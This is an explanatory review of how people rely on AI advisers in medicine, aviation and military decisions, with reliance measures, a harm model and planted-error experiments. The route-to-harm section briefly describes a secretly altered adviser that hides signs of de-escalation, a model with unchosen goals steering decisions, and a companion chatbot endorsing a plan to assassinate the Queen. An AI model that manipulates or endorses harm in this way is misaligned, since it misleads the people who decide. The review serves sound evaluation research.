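# How Human Reliance on AI Advice Can Lead to Catastrophic Decisions, and How This Is Tested

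## How harm can pass through a person who takes AI advice

Many AI systems only give a person an assessment or a recommendation, and the person chooses what to do. Such software is called a decision-support system, and doctors, pilots, intelligence analysts and military commanders all use it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives a current military example, the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command reportedly used in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A general-purpose chatbot does a similar job, less formally, when someone asks it whether a headache needs a doctor. In each case the AI system is the adviser, and the person who chooses and acts is the decider.

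If such an arrangement ends in disaster, the adviser's output is only part of the cause, because someone also had to read it and act on it. How often people act on bad advice, and whether they would still do so with many lives at stake, are questions about people as much as software. Answering them requires different tests from the ones AI developers mostly run.

### Testing the adviser and testing the pair

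When an AI system acts by itself, a tester can observe the result directly, for example by checking whether an AI agent breaks into a simulated computer network. If the system gives advice instead, the outcome that matters is the decision somebody makes after reading it. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, distinguish static evaluations, which look at isolated inputs and outputs, from interactive ones, which follow a whole conversation or measure its effect on the user. Their example is manipulative language. A static test can detect it in a reply, but finding out whether it changed anyone's decision requires measuring its effect on the reader. The researchers also point out that each reply in a long conversation may look harmless while the pattern across the conversation does damage.

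Scoring a model alone cannot measure the risk of a person acting on its advice. Suppose one adviser is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and its users always follow it, while another is wrong in 10 out of 100 but its users catch nine of those errors. The second adviser leads to one bad decision instead of two, even though it is less accurate. Users can also reject good advice and make worse decisions than the model would alone.

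A medical experiment shows how large that gap can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios. They asked them what might be wrong and how to respond, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people worked with one of three large language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest formed a control group, which showed what happens without the AI advice. They could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random to make the groups alike on average, so that a difference in their answers could be attributed to the advice rather than to the sort of person who likes chatbots.

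When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out some of the information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users then left it out of their final answer.

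Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with real users' results, and simulated patients played by another language model did better than the human participants. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at getting missing details from users. That would change the size of the gap, but measuring it would still require human participants.

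Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions for such a test: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition is meant to detect when people merely relay the AI's answer. Few evaluations meet this standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes tests with representative numbers of human participants as uncommon, apart from basic red-team exercises, in which people act as adversaries to find a system's weaknesses.

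### Four routes to harm

Advice can lead to harm by four routes, which differ mainly in who, if anyone, wants the harm to happen.

1. The advice is mistaken and the decider follows it. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI, as Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts.
2. The advice steers the decider on purpose. An adviser that someone has secretly altered to favour escalation might, for instance, leave out of its briefing every sign that the other side is backing down.
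3. The advice endorses a bad plan that the decider already has. A man who told his chatbot companion in 2021 that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen got the reply "That's very wise", according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.
4. The advice helps someone who intends harm. A novice with no training in biology might ask for instructions for making a virus and so complete a step that had been out of reach.

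Steering requires a purpose, which could come from the person who built the system, an operator, an intruder, or a model whose training left it with goals nobody chose. Steering is manipulation when it bypasses or impairs the reasoning of the person making the decision. Helping someone who intends harm is a different case, because that person's judgement does not protect anyone. Evaluators should measure uplift in this case, which is how much more a person can do with AI access than with other available tools.

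Endorsement is the hardest of the four to establish, as the case of Jaswant Singh Chail shows. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. The judge found that he had conceived of killing the Queen earlier that year, bought the crossbow on 9 November, and joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, only on 2 December (Hilliard, 2023, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). The chatbot therefore cannot have given him the idea, but it may have strengthened his intent. On 22 December he asked it whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, and it reassured him. A psychiatrist for the prosecution thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions, and one who treated him thought his loneliness, depression and suicidal state made him particularly vulnerable to encouragement.

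Yet the chatbot had also told him, on 11 December, that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered those words while hiding in the grounds and gave up because of them, and Hilliard accepted that account. Even after six days of psychiatric evidence, it is therefore unclear whether the conversations made an attack more or less likely. Judging that requires a control group to estimate what would have happened without the app, and no incident record contains one.

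### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research on mistaken advice is much older than chatbots. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happened as computers took over more of the work in aircraft cockpits, such as calculating fuel-efficient routes, detecting faults and telling the crew how to respond to them. The computers were meant to reduce human error, but Mosier and Skitka suspected that they also made new kinds of error possible, and called this automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it by the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In simpler terms, automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

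Overreliance on AI advice produces two kinds of error: commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, in which they used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges that required action 100 times in all. Half had an automated aid that indicated when to act and what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges never did, so the sensible choice was to trust the gauges whenever the two disagreed. The aid gave no instruction on six of those 100 times and a wrong instruction on another six.

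Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which it stayed silent, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid helped on the many ordinary events and hurt only on the few where it was silent or wrong. A better average is little reassurance for decisions in which one error could kill thousands of people, and a study that reported only the average would have missed this problem.

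The students did not think the aid was infallible either. On average, they estimated its reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, yet they still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the mental state of trust. A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do with a wrong answer, though quantifying that behavior is a separate problem.

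The errors seen in students at a desktop simulator also appeared when Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots of highly automated aircraft. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason to be wary of what people report about their own reasoning.

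The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead. Training people to distrust machines is therefore not a general remedy. A useful experiment has to include good advice as well as bad, because a participant who rejected all advice would score perfectly if all of it were bad.

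### The person as a safeguard

Governments still rely a good deal on the person who makes the decision. In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating suggests that when people ask for a "human in the loop", they have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov.

Petrov was the duty officer at the control centre of the Soviet early-warning satellites in the early hours of 26 September 1983. The system reported a missile on its way from the United States, then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as the highest possible. This was ordinary software, decades before modern AI, but it put Petrov in the position this section describes, with only minutes to accept or reject a machine's confident assessment.

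Chatham House, a London policy institute, has reconstructed what Petrov did. He checked readings from the other satellites, and they agreed with the first. Bad weather ruled out visual confirmation. But radar operators told him they saw no missiles, as he recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions. Five missiles also made no sense as the opening of a nuclear war. He knew the system because he had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. He called headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later, nothing had landed. Sunlight reaching the satellites' infrared sensors had set off the alarm.

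Whether Petrov prevented a war is less certain than the popular story suggests. The BBC says retaliation would have been almost certain if he had passed the warning on, but Chatham House reports that the Soviet posture was probably to launch once under attack, not on a warning alone. Several levels of command also separated Petrov from any launch order, and the General Staff would most likely have responded to a satellite alarm with no more than a preliminary command, which readies the forces to fire. Even that would have been very dangerous in the autumn of 1983.

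The Petrov case is weaker evidence that people catch machine errors than its fame suggests. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. He was on duty only because a colleague had fallen ill, and he believed that the other officers, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. People remember the night because it ended well, so it cannot show how often similar false alarms would end well. Human judgement failed earlier that month, on 1 September, when Soviet forces mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance aircraft and shot it down, killing 269 people.

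Petrov could doubt the warning because he had a second source of information, knew the system's faults well, and noticed something odd in its output. Someone making such a decision today may have none of these advantages. If an AI adviser has already merged all the sources into one assessment, there may be no separate radar crew to ask. Ibrahim and colleagues argue in their paper on overreliance that as AI systems improve, their remaining errors become more convincing and harder to detect. A human decision-maker may well stop some disasters. The way to find out how many is to deliberately give people wrong advice, under conditions as close to the real ones as possible, and count how often they reject it.

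### Catastrophic decisions and the evidence about them

The most concerning decisions are those that could kill many people: using nuclear or other mass-casualty weapons, starting a war, or causing a failure in a system that many people depend on, such as a power grid.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which an advanced model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human supervision to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a person committed it; or evades the control of its developer or user. This definition covers help for someone who intends harm, but not mistaken advice to an official with the authority to make the decision, however many people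 die as a result. The law also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer could therefore assess everything the definition covers without testing whether a commander would follow a wrong recommendation.

Most of the evidence comes from decisions far less severe than these, and Kahn and colleagues note that evidence on how militaries in particular work with AI remains limited. Researchers cannot give an officer a real launch order or let a participant build a real weapon, so they use simulated gauges, invented patients and imaginary crises. It is unclear whether people check AI advice more or less in these studies than they would in a real crisis. Real stakes might make them check more carefully, but fear and lack of time might make them check less.

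Vaccaro and colleagues propose a partial remedy for studies of uplift that use safe tasks to stand in for dangerous ones. Researchers would first describe tasks along common dimensions to judge how similar they are. Before using a safe task to draw conclusions about a less similar and more dangerous one, they would have to show that it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining at least a quarter of the variation in new data. They could check those predictions but not the final one about the dangerous task, because nobody can run that task for comparison.

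## Measuring reliance and turning it into an estimate of harm

Researchers must decide what counts as following advice before they can count how often people reject wrong advice. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's recommendation. But people often match the AI because they would have given the same answer anyway. If a doctor and an AI system both diagnose pneumonia, the match isn't evidence that the doctor relied on the system.

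### Measures of reliance

Most experiments avoid this problem by asking for an answer before showing the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch rate as the number of times the decider changes to the AI's answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements. Suppose an analyst classifies 100 satellite images, at first disagrees with the AI on 40 of them, and changes to its answer on 10. The switch rate is 25%, although the analyst's final answers match the AI's on 70 images.

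For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If an officer expects an air strike to kill 20 civilians, sees an AI estimate of 10 and settles on 14, the officer's weight of advice is (14 − 20) / (10 − 20), or 0.6. A value of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means the officer adopted it completely. The measure is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice. Neither weight of advice nor the switch rate depends on whether the officer or the AI was right, so the officer's weight of advice would be 0.6 whether the strike killed 10 civilians or 50.

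*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions into four outcomes, by whether the AI's advice was correct and whether the person followed it. In the paper's example, an AI system makes ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven. If those are the seven correct ones, all ten final decisions are right. If they include all three wrong ones, only four are right. The person follows 70% of the advice in both cases, but follows 0% of the wrong advice in the first case and 100% in the second.

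Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, combine this with the first answer to get two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. If the AI was right on 30 of the analyst's 40 disagreements with it, and the analyst switched on 9 of those 30, relative AI reliance is 30%. If the analyst was right on the other 10 and kept the first answer on 9 of them, relative self-reliance is 90%.

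Schemmer and colleagues measured these rates in 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants switched to correct advice only 29.6% of the time, and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, the rates were 38.9% and 69.5%, but only the increase in the first was statistically significant, and only barely. With or without highlighting, people who started with the right answer gave it up in more than a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong. Each correct answer earned them 12 cents, so the stakes were low.

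Both rates leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes, those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. This makes sense for studying influence, but it excludes cases such as a commander who already wants to strike and whose AI recommends striking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares how three schemes classify such a case when the first answer, the advice and the final decision are all wrong. One older scheme counts it as over-reliance, another as "detrimental reliance", and Schemmer and colleagues' scheme does not classify it. Asking people how confident they are before and after the advice recovers some of the lost information, because advice can make a person surer of a mistake they had already made.

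The follow rate on wrong advice also counts cases where the decider had already made the same mistake as the AI, so it can be much higher than relative self-reliance would suggest. For example, a decider might receive 100 pieces of wrong advice. In 60 cases the decider starts out right and switches to the AI's answer 15 times, so relative self-reliance is 45 out of 60, or 75%. In the other 40 the decider starts with the same wrong answer as the AI and keeps it. The follow rate on wrong advice is then 55%, but the advice caused at most 15 of those percentage points, unless the decider would have reconsidered any of the other 40 answers had the AI not agreed with them.

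### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

All these measures judge people by whether the advice turned out to be right, which can be unfair. If an AI system is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case and the person deciding knows nothing more, following its advice is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely the human and the AI are each to be right.

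They define the reliance level as the probability that the decider chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. In an invented example of their method, a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and each right answer earns one point. The AI is right on 45 of the 50 cases with clear images, but on only 15 of the 50 with blurred ones. Always following the AI earns 60 points and always ignoring it earns 40, so the baseline is 60, the better of the two. The ideal decider follows the AI only on clear images and earns 45 + 35 = 80 points, which is the benchmark. The 20-point gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that choosing case by case can add.

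Suppose a real person follows the AI on 40 clear images and 30 blurred ones, but otherwise can't tell which recommendations are right. The expected score is 60, no better than following the AI every time. To find out why, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal decider would score if it also had to follow the AI on 70 images. It would follow the AI on all 50 clear images and 20 blurred ones, and would score 72. The loss from relying too often is 80 − 72 = 8 points, and the loss from relying on the wrong cases is 72 − 60 = 12 points. Dividing each by the 20-point gap gives a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.6.

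Telling people how accurate the system is overall might reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss requires helping them recognise when it fails. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test, they found that people followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding their judgements to the AI's. A test like that cannot show whether people are a useful safeguard, because the participants have too little information of their own to catch the AI's errors.

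Guo and colleagues measure losses in points, so a tester can also penalize some errors more heavily than others. If a wrongful launch loses 1,000 points and a justified one gains one point, an ideal decision-maker follows a launch recommendation only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. The level of reliance that suits judging hotel reviews would be reckless in this case. The method assumes a choice between two answers, but in a crisis the best decision is often to wait or ask for more information.

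### When people see the advice

In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered first and then saw the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, and some used both designs. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes a typical answer-first experiment with 348 people. Participants read, for example, a defendant's profile, predicted whether the person would reoffend, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI prediction with a short explanation, picked out the features it mentioned to show they had read it, and gave a final prediction and confidence rating.

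This design shows whether a particular person changed their mind. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that many real systems display a recommendation before anyone has formed a view. The order does seem to matter. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalyzed data from an image classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues and found that people who answered first followed the AI less often, which brought their reliance closer to the ideal level, but also made less accurate final decisions. In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, Guo and colleagues similarly found that answering first lowered reliance loss but slightly raised discrimination loss.

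Answering first therefore itself changes how people use the advice, so a follow rate from such a study may be too low for a control room where the recommendation is already on the screen. To study that setting, it is better to show one group the advice from the start, give another group none, and compare their decisions. Researchers then can't tell who changed their mind, but they can measure how much the advice changed people's decisions overall.

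Comparing groups also works better than a switch rate when the advice comes from a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model may give arguments for both options or recommend neither, and that a user may accept its arguments but reject its recommendation. In these cases a switch rate means little, but researchers can still count how many people in each group ordered the strike.

### What to compare the AI with

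What a study can show depends on what the comparison group receives.

| The comparison group gets | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| No advice | Do people decide better or worse with the AI than by themselves? |
| Advice from a human | Does it matter that the adviser is a machine? |
| Random advice | Do people respond to the content, or to the mere presence of a recommendation? |
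| Static information, such as a manual or fact sheet | Does tailored, interactive advice add anything to the facts alone? |

Suppose 40% of participants in a fictional crisis order a strike after AI advice, compared with 25% who receive no advice, a rise of 15 percentage points. If 38% order a strike after reading the same words under a human adviser's name, very little of that rise is due to the adviser being a machine. If only 26% order one after reading a fact sheet with the same information, the facts alone explain almost none of the rise. A study with only the AI and no-advice groups would have found the same 15-point rise but could not have shown what about the advice caused it.

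Human advice can serve as a control in two ways. Researchers can show everyone identical text and change only whether it is labelled as coming from a person or an AI, which isolates people's attitude to machines. They can also use real human advisers, whose advice differs from the AI's in quality, speed and tone. This second design is closer to an organisation's choice about whether to replace a staff officer with software, but a difference between the groups is harder to explain because any of those factors could have caused it.

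Random advice is the least familiar control. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Lai and Tan showed some participants only the AI's verdict and others the verdict with randomly highlighted words. Those who saw the highlighting followed the AI more. Explanations may therefore persuade people largely because they look like explanations.

Uplift trials compare AI assistance with static information, a comparison that matters most when the concern is what a person could learn to do. For studies of mistaken advice to an official, the essential control is a group that receives no advice, because its error rate is the one the AI has to improve on.

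### From follow rates to expected harm

A follow rate alone does not show whether an AI adviser makes disasters more likely. That also depends on how often the adviser is wrong and on how often people would make the same mistake without it. A simple model combines these quantities. It covers only situations in which a severe action, such as launching a strike, would be wrong, and it needs four probabilities:

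- *e* is the chance that the AI recommends the action.
- *f* is the chance that the person follows that recommendation.
- *r* is the chance that the person acts even though the AI correctly advises against it.
- *h* is the chance that the person acts wrongly with no AI at all.

With the AI, wrongful action can come about in two ways. Either the AI recommends it and the person follows, with probability *ef*, or the AI advises against it and the person acts regardless, with probability (1 − *e*)*r*. The total is:

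rate of wrongful action with AI = *ef* + (1 − *e*)*r*

The AI adds harm when this total is larger than *h*. Rearranging gives the break-even point, assuming that people are likelier to act when the AI recommends it than when it does not (*f* greater than *r*):

AI adds harm when *e* > (*h* − *r*) / (*f* − *r*)

In an invented example, people without AI act wrongly in 0.1% of these situations. Correct advice lowers that to 0.02%, and people follow a wrong recommendation 30% of the time. The break-even value of *e* is then 0.08 / 29.98, or about 0.27%. An adviser that wrongly recommends the action more often than about once in 375 situations does more harm than good, even though people reject 70% of its wrong recommendations.

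In familiar conditions the AI might do much better than that. If *e* is 0.05%, 10,000 decisions lead to about 3.5 wrongful actions, compared with 10 without AI. But if *e* rises to 3% in unfamiliar conditions, such as when the system encounters a new kind of weapon or an enemy feeds it false data, the same 10,000 decisions lead to about 92 wrongful actions. To bring that number down to 10, people would have to reject more than 97% of the wrong recommendations instead of 70%.

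The comparison assumes that people without AI are as reliable in unfamiliar conditions as in ordinary ones, which is doubtful. If *h* rose to 1% in unfamiliar conditions, the AI would do slightly better. A fair test therefore has to measure unaided people under the same unfamiliar conditions as well as ordinary ones.

The value of *r* can also be as large as *h*, for instance if working with the AI makes people less careful without making them better at heeding its warnings. No error rate is then low enough, because the AI has no benefit to offset its mistakes. The model also leaves out the opposite failure, in which action is needed and nobody takes it. That failure requires a second calculation with its own four probabilities, and the two results may conflict.

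### Why average accuracy can hide the danger

The increase from 10 wrongful actions to 92 lowers the share of correct decisions from 99.90% to 99.08%. Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but if the actions were missile launches, there would be 82 more wrongful launches. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy is misleading whenever one kind of case is much rarer than the other, and catastrophic decisions are an extreme example.

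Averaging over conditions hides even more. Suppose that 95% of decisions arise in familiar conditions and 5% in unfamiliar ones. The expected total is then about 7.9 wrongful actions per 10,000 decisions, compared with 10 without the AI, but more than half of them come from the 5% of decisions made in unfamiliar conditions. If the unfamiliar share rises above roughly 7%, as it easily could in a war, using the AI leads to more wrongful actions than not using it.

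People can also reach the same accuracy while treating wrong advice completely differently. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine two changes to the display of an AI system that is right 70% of the time, both of which raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. After one change, people follow 30% of the advice, all of it correct, so their follow rate on wrong advice is 0%. After the other, they follow 90% of the advice, including every wrong recommendation, so their follow rate on wrong advice is 100%.

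In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time, and varied how much of its working they could see. Between the first and last conditions, final accuracy rose from 61.7% to 66.9%, but participants also followed wrong advice more often. They followed correct advice in 58.0% of all trials, up from 50.8%, and wrong advice in 16.1%, up from 14.1%. They overrode wrong advice in 8.9% of all trials, down from 10.9%. When the advice was wrong, they therefore followed it about 64% of the time, up from about 56%.

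When a study reports only averages, readers can often still work out how much wrong advice people followed. For yes-or-no decisions, the share of decisions in which people follow wrong advice is half of (100% + share of advice followed − AI accuracy − final accuracy). Schoeffer and colleagues applied such equations to an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time and participants followed 86% of its advice. Participants followed wrong advice in 28.5% of all decisions and overrode it in 4.1%, so they followed about 87% of the wrong advice. In another experiment that figure was about 50%, so there is evidently no standard value of *f* that a risk analyst could look up.

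### Rare errors, trusted systems and shared mistakes

Small experiments are a weak basis for any of these estimates. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that makes ten recommendations, seven of them right. They calculate that a person who follows seven at random and rejects the other three has an 18% chance of beating the AI's score. The problem is much worse for rare events, which may not occur in a test at all.

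A test with no errors puts an upper bound on the error rate but does not show that it is zero. If the true chance of an error is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small. The experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average. If each of 309 people made one decision and none acted wrongly, the true rate could still be almost 1%, ten times the value of *h* in the example above.

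Splitting the risk into parts makes it easier to estimate. Testers can run an AI system on thousands of cases without human participants, and about 1,100 cases with no wrong recommendation would be enough to put *e* below the 0.27% threshold. They can measure *f* by planting errors rather than waiting for rare ones to occur. If people follow 60 out of 200 planted errors, *f* is about 30%, give or take six or seven percentage points.

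The values of *h* and *r* are much harder to estimate, since both describe rare mistakes by people. Showing that *r* is no higher than 0.02% would take about 15,000 human decisions without a wrongful action. Some advisers can be shown to add harm without an estimate of *r*, because the break-even value of *e* cannot exceed *h*/*f* as long as *h* is smaller than *f*. In the example that ceiling is 0.33%, so an adviser with a higher error rate adds harm even if people never act against its correct advice. Calculating the ceiling still requires an estimate of *h*, and for decisions such as nuclear launches there are too few past cases to provide one.

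A clean record also applies only to the conditions tested. Ten thousand faultless recommendations in familiar situations are weak evidence about *e* in unfamiliar ones, and variants of one scenario can't be counted as independent trials.

Another difficulty is that *e* and *f* may depend on each other. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on very capable systems and too little on poor ones, so *f* may rise as *e* falls. Suppose developers reduce *e* from 0.2% to 0.05%, and people respond to the better record by following 90% of wrong recommendations instead of 30%. The chance that the AI misleads someone into acting, *ef*, falls only from 0.06% to 0.045%, although the system makes a quarter as many errors. The break-even point also drops, from 0.27% to about 0.09%, so a smaller rise in *e* would be enough to reach it.

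Planted-error experiments can therefore underestimate *f*, because they need far more errors than a real system would make. Schemmer and colleagues used a model with 86% accuracy but picked the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. Participants got no feedback during the main task, so they may not have noticed how often the advice was wrong. In a longer study with feedback, they would probably notice and become more suspicious, which would make people look like a better safeguard than they are. The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real ones, since people will catch crude mistakes more often than plausible ones.

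Finally, the model gives the expected number of wrongful actions but not how likely they are to happen together. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organisations may buy the same AI system and so share its weaknesses. If 100 command posts each face the same false alarm, with *e* at 0.05% and *f* at 30%, the expected number of wrongful actions is 0.015 whether the posts use unrelated systems or copies of one. With unrelated systems, two wrongful actions at once would be extremely unlikely. With identical copies that all fail together, there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that every post gets the wrong recommendation, in which case about 30 would act on it.

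Shared errors may also raise *f*. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too much on a panel of AI advisers when its members largely agreed, and that a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single system. People followed its advice more often when they could see that its assessment from photographs matched its assessment from written specifications, although the advice was no more accurate in those cases. A commander who consults three AI systems built on the same model may therefore become more confident without being better informed. Testers can check for shared errors by running the systems on the same cases and counting how often they are wrong together.

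## Experiments that give professionals wrong advice

Most experiments that deliberately give professionals wrong advice come from medicine. Researchers can reuse old scans and records for which later tests have established the correct answer, and no patient's treatment depends on what the participants decide. The method also suits other decisions with a checkable answer, such as military target identification, but there is less evidence from those areas.

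### How a planted-error experiment works

Researchers start with cases whose correct answer they know and prepare advice for each one, some of it wrong. They have to make sure that the wrong advice is actually wrong. In the simulation in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors prescribed treatment for six mannequin patients with sepsis. The researchers had first tried the cases on other doctors and found 93% agreement with their own ratings of the advice as safe or unsafe.

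Participants then work through several cases with correct advice, which gives them a reason to trust the adviser, as users of a good system would. After that, the researchers mix wrong advice in with the correct advice without telling participants. They count how often participants get the cases with wrong advice right, and compare this with how often the same people on another occasion, or a separate group, get those cases right without advice.

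Many studies compare wrong advice with correct advice instead of with no advice. This exaggerates the harm from wrong advice whenever correct advice helps. If doctors get 70% of cases right alone, 80% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice, the comparison gives a difference of 20 percentage points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 10.

### Radiologists and mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for these experiments. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that helps determine a patient's next steps. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was produced by a newly developed AI system. The system was fake, so the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. The suggestions were correct for all of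 the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Readers | Number | Correct category, with correct advice | Correct category, with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average. They still misgraded more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high.

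These figures may overstate how often readers followed the wrong advice, because a reader who rejected the AI's wrong category might have picked another wrong one. Inexperienced readers misgraded 80% of the images, so they followed the AI on at most that share. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers also acknowledged they had not tested radiologists without the AI. The 60-point gap therefore includes the benefit of correct advice, and some of it may also be due to harder images.

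Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 images is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for anyone. He considers the experiment good evidence that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but not an estimate of how much accuracy they would lose in routine screening. Other specialties show smaller gaps. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong.

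### Comparing wrong advice with no advice

Unlike the earlier mammography study, a 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues compared readers' performance with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images both ways. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These misses were omission errors, since the AI had recommended nothing. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at the unmarked cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The missing prompts seem to have changed where readers searched, before they reached a decision.

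False alarms can mislead readers too, though experience may protect them better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without AI. The least experienced readers rated the scans with false AI alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. They seem to have judged the marked spots for themselves, though 30 readings is a small sample and the unchanged total could hide changes in opposite directions.

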